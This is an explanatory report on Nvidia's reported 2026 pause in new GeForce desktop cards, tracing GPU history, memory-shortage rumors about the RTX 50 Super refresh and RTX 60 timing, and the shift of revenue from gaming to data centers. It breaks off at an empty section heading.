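# Nvidia's 2026 pause in new gaming graphics cards and its shift to AI data centers

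## How Nvidia's gaming chips became AI chips

Nvidia is an American chip designer based in Santa Clara, California. It built its business on graphics cards for PC gaming, which it has sold under the name GeForce since 1999. It now also sells related chips to data centers, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and that business has far outgrown gaming. In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Nvidia would launch no new gaming graphics card that year, because memory chips were scarce and were going to AI products. This reported pause involves two businesses that share chip designs, manufacturers and memory suppliers, because games and AI need much the same arithmetic.

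### What a GPU does

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at once. The central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in a computer, has a few powerful cores, each able to work through a long program with many decisions. A GPU has thousands of simpler cores that all perform roughly the same operation on different numbers.

Games need such a chip because drawing a scene takes a lot of arithmetic. Software describes every character and building as a mesh of triangles, and every corner of a triangle (a vertex) as coordinates in three-dimensional space. To find where a vertex falls on the flat screen, the GPU multiplies its coordinates by a matrix, a grid of numbers that represents the positions of the object and the viewer. With the usual four-by-four matrix, this takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions, so an object with 100,000 vertices needs 1.6 million multiplications.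 The GPU then calculates the color of each pixel. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, so at 60 frames a second the GPU calculates nearly 500 million pixel colors every second.

Graphics work is easy to split into parallel calculations, according to the *Applications* chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*. The program multiplies every vertex of a rigid object by the same matrix, has hardly any decisions to make, and can process each vertex without waiting for the result of another.

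A neural network, the type of program behind modern AI, has the same properties. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by its own weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. The formula for a whole layer is y = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the matrix of weights, b a list of constants and f the function. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million multiplications each time it runs, and again no unit's result depends on another's in the same layer. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, using a very large number of examples. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which, according to IEEE's *Graphics Processing Units*, "maps naturally onto the GPU's parallel core array".

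Games and neural networks also place similar demands on memory. A game stores large images of surfaces (textures), and a network in training updates all its weights and intermediate values at every step. This data is too big for the small, fast memory (cache) inside an ordinary processor, so the speed at which data moves to and from main memory often limits the speed of the whole calculation. GPU designers had already accepted slower clocks and less efficient handling of decisions in code in return for the parallel cores and fast memory that gamers wanted, and this design happened to suit neural networks as well.

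### From game cards to data centers

Jensen Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded Nvidia on April 5, 1993. According to NVIDIA's *Corporate Timeline*, they aimed to bring 3D graphics to games and multimedia. The company released its first graphics processor, the NV1, in 1995. According to Built In's *Inside Nvidia's Rise From Chipmaker to AI Kingmaker*, the RIVA chips of 1997 secured its place in gaming. Nvidia shipped more than a million of the first model, the RIVA 128, within four months. In 1998 it signed a multi-year partnership with Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs and still makes Nvidia's.

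On August 31, 1999, Nvidia announced the GeForce 256. Until then, PC graphics chips had mostly left the vertex arithmetic and lighting of a scene to the CPU. The GeForce 256 did this work on the same chip that drew the pixels. According to NVIDIA (1999), it had nearly 23 million transistors, the tiny switches that make up a processor, and could process 15 million polygons and 480 million pixels a second. Nvidia presented it as the world's first GPU, a description that CNNfn's *nVidia readies for battle* (1999) attributed to the company. Under Nvidia's own definition, recorded in the Centre for Computing History's *Nvidia releases GeForce 256*, a GPU had to combine these functions on one chip and process at least 10 million polygons a second. The term is now used more loosely for any chip of this type from any maker.

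Early GPUs could only do graphics. That changed as designers let game developers write their own short routines for placing vertices and coloring pixels, because the values used for colors could also represent other data. A researcher could set up a scientific calculation as an image, have the graphics card draw it and read the answer from the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues cite two early examples with neural networks. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues ran a two-layer network on a GPU three times as fast as on their CPU. In 2006, Chellapilla and colleagues did something similar with convolutional networks, which are well suited to images.

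A threefold gain was modest given how awkward the programming was. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, a programming system that lets people write general-purpose code for a GPU in a language resembling C, without having to frame the work as graphics. CUDA runs on every Nvidia GPU, according to the *Business* section of the company's annual filing. So a graduate student could buy a gaming card, learn to program it, and later use the same skills and much of the same code on far more expensive hardware. Deep learning researchers adopted CUDA quickly and had published work using it by 2009.

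The best-known result came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto and two colleagues entered a convolutional network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They had trained AlexNet on about 1.2 million labeled pictures for five to six days, using two GeForce GTX 580 cards, ordinary gaming products with 3 GB of memory each. According to NVIDIA's *Game-Changer* (2024), the network easily beat software that vision specialists had written by hand. The cards' memory was one of the main limits on the network's size, and the team expected that faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone would improve the result.

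In its filing, Nvidia calls AlexNet AI's "Big Bang" moment. The company has an obvious interest in that story, but IEEE also treats the result as a turning point. Goodfellow and colleagues date the surge in the use of graphics cards slightly earlier, to the arrival of GPUs that could run any code. Either way, researchers came to Nvidia through hardware whose development gamers had funded.

Nvidia had sold cards for scientific computing since 2007, most of which used chips from its graphics range. After AlexNet, it began to design products specifically for AI. In 2016 it released the DGX-1, a computer with eight GPUs, and Huang gave the first one to OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. In 2017 Nvidia introduced its first GPU with Tensor Cores, which are circuits specialized in multiplying matrices. It describes the GPU as "built from the ground-up for the new era of AI". GPUs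 and similar chips that companies buy to train and run AI models are usually called AI accelerators.

The two branches never separated completely. In 2018, Nvidia added Tensor Cores to its gaming cards with the GeForce RTX 20 series, where they run DLSS, which uses a neural network to raise frame rates. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) still describes a "unified underlying architecture" for data centers, gaming, professional graphics and cars, which lets one research effort serve all four markets.

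### How a graphics card reaches the shop

Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC, which prints many copies of a design on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cuts them apart into pieces called dies. The die in the RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025, has 92 billion transistors, 4,000 times as many as the GeForce 256. One die design can be used in several products. The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000, a card for professional users, use versions of the same die, but the gaming card has 32 GB of memory and the professional one has up to 96 GB.

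Other contractors package and test the dies, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. Manufacturing takes long enough that Nvidia has to commit early. The company tells shareholders that in periods of growth it may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums or put down deposits to secure supply. Nvidia therefore has to decide how many gaming cards to make well before they go on sale.

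Most cards then pass through a board partner, a company such as Asus or MSI that mounts the GPU and its memory on a circuit board, adds power supply circuits and a cooler, and sells the card under its own brand. This arrangement dates back to the first GeForce in 1999, when Nvidia listed six board makers, including Asus. Nvidia also sells some cards of its own design, called Founders Editions. NVIDIA's *Blackwell GeForce RTX 50 Series Opens New World of AI Computer Graphics* (2025) announced starting prices of $1,999 for the RTX 5090, $999 for the RTX 5080, $749 for the RTX 5070 Ti and $549 for the RTX 5070. Board partners charge more for faster or better-cooled versions, and shops set their own prices, so buyers can pay a good deal more even when Nvidia's list prices stay the same.

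AI accelerators rely on TSMC and the same three memory makers as gaming cards, but they are assembled and sold differently. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble the finished products, and data center customers typically receive modules or whole racks of equipment. Hardly any of this equipment is sold in the shops where gamers buy their cards.

### Three names for memory

Computers, phones, graphics cards and AI accelerators all use DRAM as their working memory. A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor behind a transistor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to keep restoring it; reading a cell also refreshes it, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall*. GDDR7 is a fast type of DRAM whose chips sit on the circuit board around the GPU. It debuted on the RTX 50 series, according to Wccftech's *Micron Confirms 24Gb GDDR7 Modules With 36 Gbps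 Speeds*, and the RTX PRO 6000 also uses it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies linked by vertical connections through the silicon, and it sits beside the processor in the same package. The short distance and many connections let it move far more data at once. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes one such stack from a recent Nvidia accelerator, with 12 DRAM dies of 3 GB each on a base die, 36 GB in all.

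AnandTech's *Micron's GDDR7 Chip Smiles for the Camera* expected GDDR7, a memory associated with gaming, to also suit AI accelerators for inference (running models that are already trained), where buyers want something cheaper than the HBM associated with AI. Gaming cards can thus compete with AI products for finished GDDR7 chips as well as for the factory space where memory makers produce every type of DRAM.

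### Generations and refreshes

Nvidia releases its gaming cards in generations, which are families of cards that share a new chip architecture and range in price from a few hundred dollars to two thousand. It usually releases the expensive models first and the cheaper ones over the following months. The RTX 20 series came out in 2018, the RTX 30 series in 2020, the RTX 40 series in 2022 and the RTX 50 series, which uses an architecture named Blackwell, in January 2025. New generations have therefore arrived roughly every two years, though the last gap was somewhat longer. Nvidia's releases once came much faster. In 2000, it launched three GeForce2 models between April and August.

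Nvidia reports its finances by fiscal year, which ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered by the year in which it ends. Fiscal year 2027 (FY27) therefore runs from January 26, 2026 to January 31, 2027, and NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists it as a 53-week year.

Between generations, Nvidia sometimes releases a refresh, which keeps the architecture of existing cards but changes their speed, memory or price. It sold refreshes under the name Super for the RTX 20 series in 2019 and the RTX 40 series in January 2024. The RTX 4070 Ti Super had 16 GB of memory, up from 12 GB in the RTX 4070 Ti, and the RTX 4080 Super cost $200 less than the card it replaced. The RTX 30 desktop cards never had a Super version, though Nvidia added other models to that series in 2021.

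A refresh costs little to develop because the hardest part, the architecture, already exists, but it can still use a lot of memory. A newer 24-gigabit GDDR7 chip holds 3 GB and an older 16-gigabit one holds 2 GB, so a card with eight chips can go from 16 GB to 24 GB on the same die if Nvidia can get the chips. When new generations arrive about every two years, a calendar year without one is ordinary. Refreshes and cheaper models normally fill that year, so one with no new GeForce card of any sort would be unusual.

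## What was reported in February 2026 and what Nvidia launched that year

On February 5, 2026, The Information reported that Nvidia would not release a new gaming graphics card that year, for the first time in three decades. Wayne Ma and Qianer Liu (2026), in *Nvidia to Delay New Gaming Chip Due to Memory Chip Shortage*, relied on two unnamed "people with direct knowledge of the matter".

The article is behind a paywall, so much of it reached the public through quotations and summaries on other sites. Some of those sites added their own estimates, which readers could easily mistake for part of the original.

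### The claims and their sources

The central claim was that Nvidia had delayed an incremental update to the RTX 50 series, code-named Kicker, which it had finished designing and planned to release in 2026. Managers told employees and suppliers about the delay in December 2025, without giving a new date. Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60 reportedly delayed until 2028* quotes this passage at length, including the managers' explanation that memory was scarce and expensive and that Nvidia needed to give its AI chips priority in memory production. The quoted text calls this "one reason", so there may have been others. Kicker is almost certainly the update that hardware sites had been calling the RTX 50 Super series, although the quoted passages use only the code name.

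Ma and Liu also reported that Nvidia was cutting production of the RTX 50 cards already on sale, a claim that PC Gamer's *Nvidia reportedly won't release any new RTX graphics cards this year* (2026) attributes to one of the two sources. Ma and Liu did not say how large the cut was, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia might not have any new gaming GPUs in 2026* (2026). The figures circulating at the time, 15% to 20% in one version and up to 40% in another, came from earlier rumors.

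One source also said Nvidia had planned to start mass production of the next generation, likely to be called the RTX 60 series, at the end of 2027. The delay to Kicker would push that back, but the article again gave no new date.

The pause also affected buyers other than gamers. In its summary of the article, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans No New Gaming GPU in 2026 Amid Memory Tightness* (2026) mentions universities, startups and the technology units of Chinese state-owned companies. US export controls limit access to Nvidia's best AI chips, and these customers had increasingly turned to its newest gaming GPUs to train and run AI models.

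The February article deserves more weight than a forum post because its two named reporters knew who their sources were and obtained a comment from Nvidia. But outsiders cannot question those sources, and the claims about the production cut and the RTX 60 schedule each seem to come from only one of them. The article was also partly a forecast, and Nvidia still had almost eleven months to change its plans.

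### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia responded with a short statement, which Straw (2026) printed in full in *Nvidia Won't Release A New Graphics Card This Year*. The company said demand for GeForce GPUs was strong and memory supply was constrained. It added, "We continue to ship all GeForce SKUs" (an SKU is a single product model), and said it was working with suppliers to get as much memory as possible.

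Nvidia's statement and the article's claims could all be true, because a company can keep shipping every model while making fewer of each and launching nothing new. Nvidia did not mention Kicker, the December decision, the RTX 60 series or AI chips. It confirmed that a memory shortage was affecting its gaming business, without confirming or denying how it had decided to respond.

TechRadar recognized the wording of Nvidia's assurance from a little earlier, when rumors claimed that the company had stopped making the RTX 5070 Ti. Nvidia had also flatly denied that rumor, but it issued no such denial in February. The missing denial is only weak evidence that the February report was right, since chip companies seldom discuss products they have not announced.

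### The Super refresh through the year

Nvidia never announced an RTX 50 Super card, so the reports about it can't be checked against a company statement. Apart from The Information's article and one July report, the claims about the refresh come from leaks, which are posts by people who have, or say they have, contacts at Nvidia or its suppliers. Hardware sites repeat these posts with varying degrees of caution.

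Leaked specifications collected by Club386 describe three cards with more memory and few other changes. The RTX 5070 Super would have had 18 GB, up from 12 GB, while the RTX 5070 Ti Super and RTX 5080 Super would each have had 24 GB, up from 16 GB. Only the 5070 Super would have gained processing cores, going from 6,144 to 6,400. The extra memory would have come from using 3 GB GDDR7 chips instead of 2 GB ones.

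A memory shortage hurts a refresh like this badly because two 24 GB cards use as many gigabytes of memory as three 16 GB cards. Nvidia also could not easily have left out the extra memory and sold the cards on higher clock speeds alone. PC Gamer's testers had found that owners can reliably overclock the existing RTX 50 cards, or run them faster than the factory setting, and the site doubted that many people would pay for a refresh that offered only speed.

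The leaked release date had already changed before Ma and Liu published. After a rumor that Nvidia had canceled the refresh, a leaker known as MEGAsizeGPU said the company had only postponed it from the first quarter of 2026 to the third, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA told AIB partners it has NOT canceled RTX 50 SUPER plans*. Many observers still expected to see the cards at CES, the January electronics trade show in Las Vegas. Nvidia showed no new GPU there, for the first time in five years according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (2026).

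Three reasons for an indefinite delay soon appeared on Board Channels, a Chinese forum for people in the PC hardware supply chain, according to TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 50 SUPER Series 'delayed indefinitely' as NVIDIA informs its partners*. Memory was expensive and would stay scarce for years, data centers and workstations wanted more GPUs, and AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics cards, was not expected to launch anything new in 2026. If the claim about AMD is right, the lack of competition made it easy for Nvidia to postpone a refresh that the shortage had made expensive. The claim rests only on a leak, but it fits with the "one reason" in The Information's account.

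The forum and The Information both reported that Nvidia had postponed the refresh without setting a new date. The two reports may not be independent. If Nvidia told its suppliers in December, as Ma and Liu reported, the forum's members and the reporters' sources could all have been repeating the same message.

In June, rumors conflicted over when Nvidia would release the RTX 50 Super cards. On June 5, Allan (2026) reported a rumor in *Nvidia RTX 5000 Super GPU refreshes could be out in 2026* that the cards were back on track for that year, possibly with an RTX 5060 Super among them. Four days later, Hayton (2026) reported another rumor in *Nvidia's RTX 50 Super GPUs will allegedly show up in early 2027* that they would arrive the following year.

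In July, the hardware site VideoCardz cited a source at one board partner, who said that the company already had RTX 50 Super GPUs but that Nvidia had put the products on hold because 3 GB GDDR7 chips cost too much. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had stopped supplying board partners with memory for each GPU in late 2025, so they had to buy it themselves in a tight market. They could lose money on every card if they kept to Nvidia's suggested prices, but passing on the cost would make the cards far more expensive than Nvidia had intended.

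This report had a source, but only one person at one company. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5000 Super GPUs rumored to be ready* assumed that the "graphics cards" the partner had received were bare GPU chips. It also said Nvidia was still supplying memory with them, which contradicts Tom's Hardware. The main point is more believable than the details, because one would expect a partner to have finished chips in July if Nvidia had completed the design before December.

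By the fall, the rumors were about a 24 GB RTX 5080, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* mentioned in October as the rumored new top model. On October 30, Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 24GB May Replace 16GB Card Right After Christmas*, relayed a post from a Board Channels affiliate saying the card would soon replace the 16 GB version, perhaps in January 2027. Three days later, in *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5080 24GB Launch Rumor Hits A Major Roadblock*, Lilly reported that board partners had received neither design materials nor test kits. On November 11, Lilly's *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080?* relayed word that Nvidia had scrapped the card because of the price of GDDR7 and gone back to the 16 GB model. The French site Clubic carried the same news a week later in Nerces (2026), *Tout ça pour ça ! NVIDIA annulerait la GeForce RTX 5080 24 Go*.

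All the reports about this 24 GB card were leaks, and they followed each other so quickly that Nvidia may never have settled on a plan. The card's reported cancellation has little bearing on the 2026 pause, since it would probably have gone on sale in 2027.

Leakers predicted release dates poorly over the year. MEGAsizeGPU had predicted a Super card for the third quarter of 2026, but none came out that quarter. The Information's forecast held up better. Ma and Liu had said that Nvidia would not release the Super series in 2026, and more than nine months later, on November 11, Lilly wrote that nothing from the series had yet appeared.

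### Was it the first such year in three decades?

That depends on what counts as new. Ma and Liu wrote of a new "graphics processing unit for gaming", which could mean a new architecture, chip or product. TechRadar took it to include refreshes such as the Super cards. In the table below, a chip is new if its die had not been in a gaming product before. Each row gives one example, and the years are when products went on sale.

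| Year | New architecture | New chip and a product that used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Yes | NV1 (Diamond Edge 3D) |
| 1996 | No | None |
| 1997 | Yes | NV3 (RIVA 128) |
| 1998 | Yes | NV4 (RIVA TNT) |
| 1999 | Yes | NV10 (GeForce 256) |
| 2000 | No | NV15 (GeForce2 GTS) |
| 2001 | Yes | NV20 (GeForce3) |
| 2002 | No | NV25 (GeForce4 Ti 4600) |
| 2003 | Yes | NV30 (GeForce FX 5800) |
| 2004 | Yes | NV40 (GeForce 6800) |
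| 2005 | No | G70 (GeForce 7800 GTX) |
| 2006 | Yes | G80 (GeForce 8800 GTX) |
| 2007 | No | G92 (GeForce 8800 GT) |
| 2008 | No | GT200 (GeForce GTX 280) |
| 2009 | No | GT215 (GeForce GT 240) |
| 2010 | Yes | GF100 (GeForce GTX 480) |
| 2011 | No | GF114 (GeForce GTX 560 Ti) |
| 2012 | Yes | GK104 (GeForce GTX 680) |
| 2013 | No | GK110 (GeForce GTX Titan) |
| 2014 | Yes | GM204 (GeForce GTX 980) |
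| 2015 | No | GM206 (GeForce GTX 960) |
| 2016 | Yes | GP104 (GeForce GTX 1080) |
| 2017 | No | GP108 (GeForce GT 1030) |
| 2018 | Yes | TU102 (GeForce RTX 2080 Ti) |
| 2019 | No | TU116 (GeForce GTX 1660 Ti) |
| 2020 | Yes | GA102 (GeForce RTX 3080) |
| 2021 | No | GA106 (GeForce RTX 3060) |
| 2022 | Yes | AD102 (GeForce RTX 4090) |
| 2023 | No | AD104 (GeForce RTX 4070 Ti) |
| 2024 | No | None (the RTX 40 Super cards reused existing chips) |
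| 2025 | Yes | GB202 (GeForce RTX 5090) |

Nvidia released no new gaming chip in 1996. The company was three years old, its only product, the NV1, had sold poorly, and the successor it was developing for the console maker Sega never reached the market. It released the RIVA 128 in August 1997. From then through 2025, Nvidia launched at least one new gaming product every year, a run of 29 years. "Three decades" is therefore fair, though TrendForce's "nearly three decades" is slightly more exact. The claim has to cover Nvidia's gaming chips in general, because the GeForce name dates only from 1999 and a record for that brand alone could span at most 27 years.

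If only new architectures count as launches, 2026 was not unusual. Nvidia introduced no new gaming architecture in 15 of the 31 years from 1995 to 2025. The count is debatable for some of the older years because Nvidia's early designs changed gradually, but since 2010 the company has clearly introduced a new one about every two years.

If it means a new chip, the claim is wrong. Nvidia released no new gaming chip in 2024 either, since that year's three RTX 40 Super cards all used dies introduced in 2022 or 2023. The canceled refresh would not have brought a new chip in 2026, because its leaked core counts fit within dies that Nvidia was already selling. When Ma and Liu wrote that Nvidia would release no new "chip", they must have meant a new product.

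The claim holds if a launch means a new model of desktop graphics card. Even the quiet years met that standard, sometimes narrowly. The main new cards of 2024 all went on sale in January, and the next generation arrived a year later. After the RTX 5050 in the summer of 2025, the next desktop model was expected to be a Super card, but Nvidia had not released it by mid-November 2026.

### What players got in 2026

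Nvidia released a new GeForce product in 2026, which counts against reading the claim as covering the whole brand. On April 28, in an article about a driver update for the game *Conan Exiles Enhanced*, the company announced a version of the GeForce RTX 5070 Laptop GPU with 12 GB of memory, to be sold alongside the 8 GB version. Burnes (2026), in *Conan Exiles Enhanced GeForce Game Ready Driver Released*, explained that most GeForce products used 2 GB GDDR7 chips and that 3 GB chips would give laptop makers "an additional pool of memory". This explanation is Nvidia's own, and the statement began by repeating, almost word for word, what the company had said in February about strong demand and constrained memory.

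Nvidia changed only the memory in the 12 GB version of the RTX 5070 laptop GPU. It confirmed to Club386 that the processor was the same GB206 chip with the same 4,608 cores (*It's official*). Four 3 GB memory chips replaced four 2 GB ones, and the specifications in NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX* list the same bandwidth of 384 GB per second for both versions. The FPS Review expected the new version to ship around June (*NVIDIA Officially Launches RTX 5070 Laptop GPU 12GB Configuration, Ships June-ish*, 2026). In *Nvidia has quietly announced the 12 GB RTX 5070 mobile*, PC Gamer pointed out that it contradicted the reports of no new gaming graphics in 2026. It does contradict the broadest version of those reports, but not the claim about desktop cards, because a laptop GPU is built into the machine and not sold as a card.

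In April, Nvidia used 3 GB memory chips to get more gaming products to market, but in July, according to the board partner, the price of the same type of chip was holding back the Super cards. These can both be true, because a 12 GB laptop needs four of the chips while a 24 GB desktop card needs eight, and prices may have risen in the meantime. But some 3 GB chips were available for gaming, so the decision to hold the Super cards must have been at least partly about cost.

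Leakers had also described a still smaller variant, an RTX 5050 with 9 GB of memory, but it never appeared. Board partners had heard nothing from Nvidia about it by July 1, when Lilly (2026) published *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5050 9GB May Be Dead*. VideoCardz still listed it among the expected cards later that month. Even an entry-level model like this would have ended the pause if it had gone on sale in 2026.

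In July, new units of the RTX 3060, a 2021 card with 12 GB of memory, went on sale in the US. At CES in January, Huang had said that "it's a good idea" to consider bringing back older GeForce models, which Straw presented as a firmer commitment than it was. According to TechSpot, Nvidia had discontinued the RTX 3060 in 2024, and the last stock had probably run out by December 2025. Newegg listed an MSI version on July 5 at the original launch price of $329.99. Leakers were more accurate this time: MEGAsizeGPU had predicted a return in June, and a post on Board Channels had predicted July.

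Some of these cards were new in a narrow sense. Tom's Hardware's *Legacy Nvidia RTX 3060 12GB returns to retail* found a Gigabyte card marked "Rev2.0" that otherwise looked identical to the original, and its *Palit officially announces RTX 3060 return* reported that Palit, another board partner, had announced a new design. But board partners often release new coolers and circuit boards for existing GPUs, and people don't usually count these as Nvidia launches. The RTX 3060 was convenient to bring back because it avoids the two scarcest inputs. Samsung makes its GPU on an older process with spare capacity, and the card uses an older type of memory than GDDR7. However, Tom's Hardware found the newer RTX 5060 far better for a few dollars more, and even the entry-level RTX 5050 was faster in its recent tests.

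In October, Nvidia launched RTX Spark, a processor for laptops and compact desktops that includes a Blackwell GPU. It can run games, and by November reviewers had tested an HP laptop built around it. RTX Spark comes only as part of a complete computer, so people can't use it to upgrade an existing PC. It could still count as the end of the pause if a gaming GPU is defined as any Nvidia graphics processor that can play games.

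Nvidia also kept developing its software for players, with a new version of its image software, DLSS 5, in 2026. Players download this software, so Nvidia can offer it without buying more memory. In a year without new cards, NVIDIA's *GeForce at Gamescom 2026* (2026), the company's program for the August games fair in Cologne, promised demonstrations of upcoming games, GeForce trading cards and prize draws for RTX 50 cards, a series launched 19 months earlier.

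A narrower version of the February claim is correct. Nvidia launched no new GeForce desktop card model between January and mid-November 2026, though it had previously released a new gaming graphics product every calendar year since 1996. It did launch a new GeForce configuration for laptops and a new processor that can run games.

### How long until the RTX 60 series?

The Information gave no launch date for the next generation, so every reported date is an estimate or a leak. Club386 assumed that mass production at the end of 2027 would have led to a launch at CES in January 2028. heise's *Nvidia Graphics Cards* allowed more time between production and sale, and said the cards cannot be expected before summer 2028 if production now starts in early 2028 at the earliest.

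By either calculation, the original plan would already have meant a launch in 2028, although both sites presented that date as the result of the delay. If the sources were right about the old schedule, Nvidia had lengthened its usual two-year release cycle before it postponed Kicker, and nobody outside the company knows how much time the memory shortage has added. In January, TweakTown had still expected the RTX 60 series earlier, in the second half of 2027.

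Leakers still disagreed in September about when the RTX 60 series would launch. WinFuture's *Nvidia plant Start der GeForce-RTX-60-Serie angeblich doch für H1/2027* (2026) reported a rumor of a launch in the first half of 2027. Six days later, TweakTown's *RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (2026) reported that several leakers expected 2028. The earlier date is less likely because Nvidia would have to have moved production forward by many months during a shortage.

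The first RTX 50 cards went on sale in January 2025, so the possible gaps are easy to work out.

| RTX 60 launch | Months after RTX 50 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | 24 to 29 | Leak reported by WinFuture |
| January 2028 | 36 | Club386's estimate from the original production plan |
| Summer 2028 | 41 to 43 | heise's estimate after the delay |
| December 2028 | 47 | Latest possible date in 2028 |

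The RTX 30 series came 24 months after the RTX 20 series, the RTX 40 series came 25 months after that, and the RTX 50 series came another 27 months later. A launch in 2028 would therefore mean a wait of at least three years, and possibly almost four. Club386 suggested that this could be the longest gap between two Nvidia generations. It would be if generations are counted by card numbering, but Nvidia once took 40 months to move to a new architecture, from the GeForce 8800 GTX in November 2006 to the GTX 480 in March 2010. The RTX 60 series would have to arrive after May 2028 to exceed that. Between 2006 and 2010, Nvidia released many new chips and cards based on the older architecture, whereas buyers in 2026 had a relaunched RTX 3060.

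The RTX 60 cards are expected to use an architecture called Rubin. According to heise, Nvidia planned to supply Rubin to the largest cloud companies in 2026, potentially two years before any gaming version. With Ampere, the architecture of the RTX 30 series, gamers waited only about four months after the first data center product in 2020. PC Gamer reported that Nvidia is due to have moved its AI products to Feynman, the architecture after Rubin, by 2028, so new gaming cards could arrive a generation behind them.

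## What Nvidia's accounts show

Gaming's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 56% in FY16, the fiscal year that ended in January 2016, to 7% in FY26. The data center share rose from 7% to 90% over the same period. Data centers were already Nvidia's main source of revenue well before it put off its new gaming cards.

### Revenue since FY16

The table uses the market breakdown from Nvidia's annual and quarterly filings. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the shares are calculated from unrounded figures. Professional graphics, cars and a few smaller businesses make up the rest of the total.

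| Fiscal year | Total | Gaming | Gaming share | Data center | Data center share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY16 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 56% | 0.3 | 7% |
| FY17 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 59% | 0.8 | 12% |
| FY18 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 57% | 1.9 | 20% |
| FY19 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 53% | 2.9 | 25% |
| FY20 | 10.9 | 5.5 | 51% | 3.0 | 27% |
| FY21 | 16.7 | 7.8 | 47% | 6.7 | 40% |
| FY22 | 26.9 | 12.5 | 46% | 10.6 | 39% |
| FY23 | 27.0 | 9.1 | 34% | 15.0 | 56% |
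| FY24 | 60.9 | 10.4 | 17% | 47.5 | 78% |
| FY25 | 130.5 | 11.4 | 9% | 115.2 | 88% |
| FY26 | 215.9 | 16.0 | 7% | 193.7 | 90% |

Nvidia's gaming category covered GeForce GPUs for desktops and laptops, processors for Nintendo's consoles, and the game-streaming service GeForce NOW. Nvidia assigned revenue by product, not by buyer, so sales of RTX 5090 cards to a startup training an AI model counted as gaming revenue. The data center category includes networking equipment, CPUs and software as well as GPUs.

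Gaming revenue is also much smaller than what gamers spend, because Nvidia records only what a board partner pays for the chip. It records that revenue when the partner buys the chip, which can be months before anyone buys the finished card.

### When data centers overtook gaming

Nvidia's data center revenue first exceeded its gaming revenue in the quarter that ended on July 26, 2020, at $1.75 billion against $1.65 billion. Nvidia had just bought Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, which contributed about 14% of the company's revenue that quarter, or roughly $0.5 billion. Without Mellanox, data center revenue would have been about $1.2 billion, well below gaming revenue.

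Gaming then led again for six quarters, helped by the RTX 30 series. Data centers moved ahead in the quarter that ended on May 1, 2022, with $3.75 billion in revenue to gaming's $3.62 billion, and have stayed ahead since. FY23, which ended in January 2023, was the first fiscal year in which they brought in more than gaming.

Part of the gap between data center and gaming revenue in FY23 came from a 27% fall in gaming revenue, as demand from the pandemic and from cryptocurrency miners faded. But data center revenue rose 41% that year, to $15.0 billion, and would have passed gaming even if gaming had stayed at its FY22 level of $12.5 billion.

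OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months before FY23 ended. Data center revenue had therefore overtaken gaming revenue before the surge in AI spending that followed. The surge greatly widened a modest lead. Data center revenue more than tripled in FY24 and more than doubled again in FY25.

### A smaller share of a much larger company

Nvidia's gaming revenue grew in eight of the ten years after FY16 and reached a record $16.0 billion in FY26. That was nearly six times its gaming revenue in FY16 and more than three times its total revenue that year. Gaming's share of Nvidia's revenue has fallen, and reports often mistake this for a fall in gaming sales.

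Gaming's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 46% in FY22 to 7% in FY26 because the rest of the company grew much faster. Gaming revenue grew 29% over that period, while total revenue grew by a factor of 8.02. Gaming would have needed about $100 billion of revenue in FY26 to keep its 46% share.

Gaming revenue slumped after its FY22 peak, then reached a new peak in FY26. US consumer prices rose by nearly a fifth over those four years, so revenue grew by less than 10% in real terms. FY26 was also a favorable year to measure, because most of the RTX 50 series launched that year.

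In the quarter that ended in October 2025, gaming revenue was $4.27 billion, up 30% from a year earlier and down 1% from the previous quarter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. NVIDIA (2025) reported that its total revenue grew faster over the year, rising 62% to $57.0 billion, and that its data center revenue rose 66% to $51.2 billion. Gaming's share of total revenue therefore fell from about 9% to 7.5%.

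These were the latest published results when Nvidia reportedly delayed the refresh in December 2025. They make it unlikely that Nvidia was reacting to a collapse in gaming sales, although its managers would have had newer internal figures and forecasts.

The quarter that ended in January 2026 was the last for which Nvidia reported gaming revenue separately. Gaming revenue was $3.7 billion, down 13% from the October quarter but up 47% from a year earlier, when few cards had been available in the weeks before the RTX 50 launch. Nvidia told investors it expected limited supply to hold back gaming sales in the next quarter and beyond. This warning was more specific than its statement to the press earlier that month because it linked the shortage to future revenue.

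### The change of May 2026

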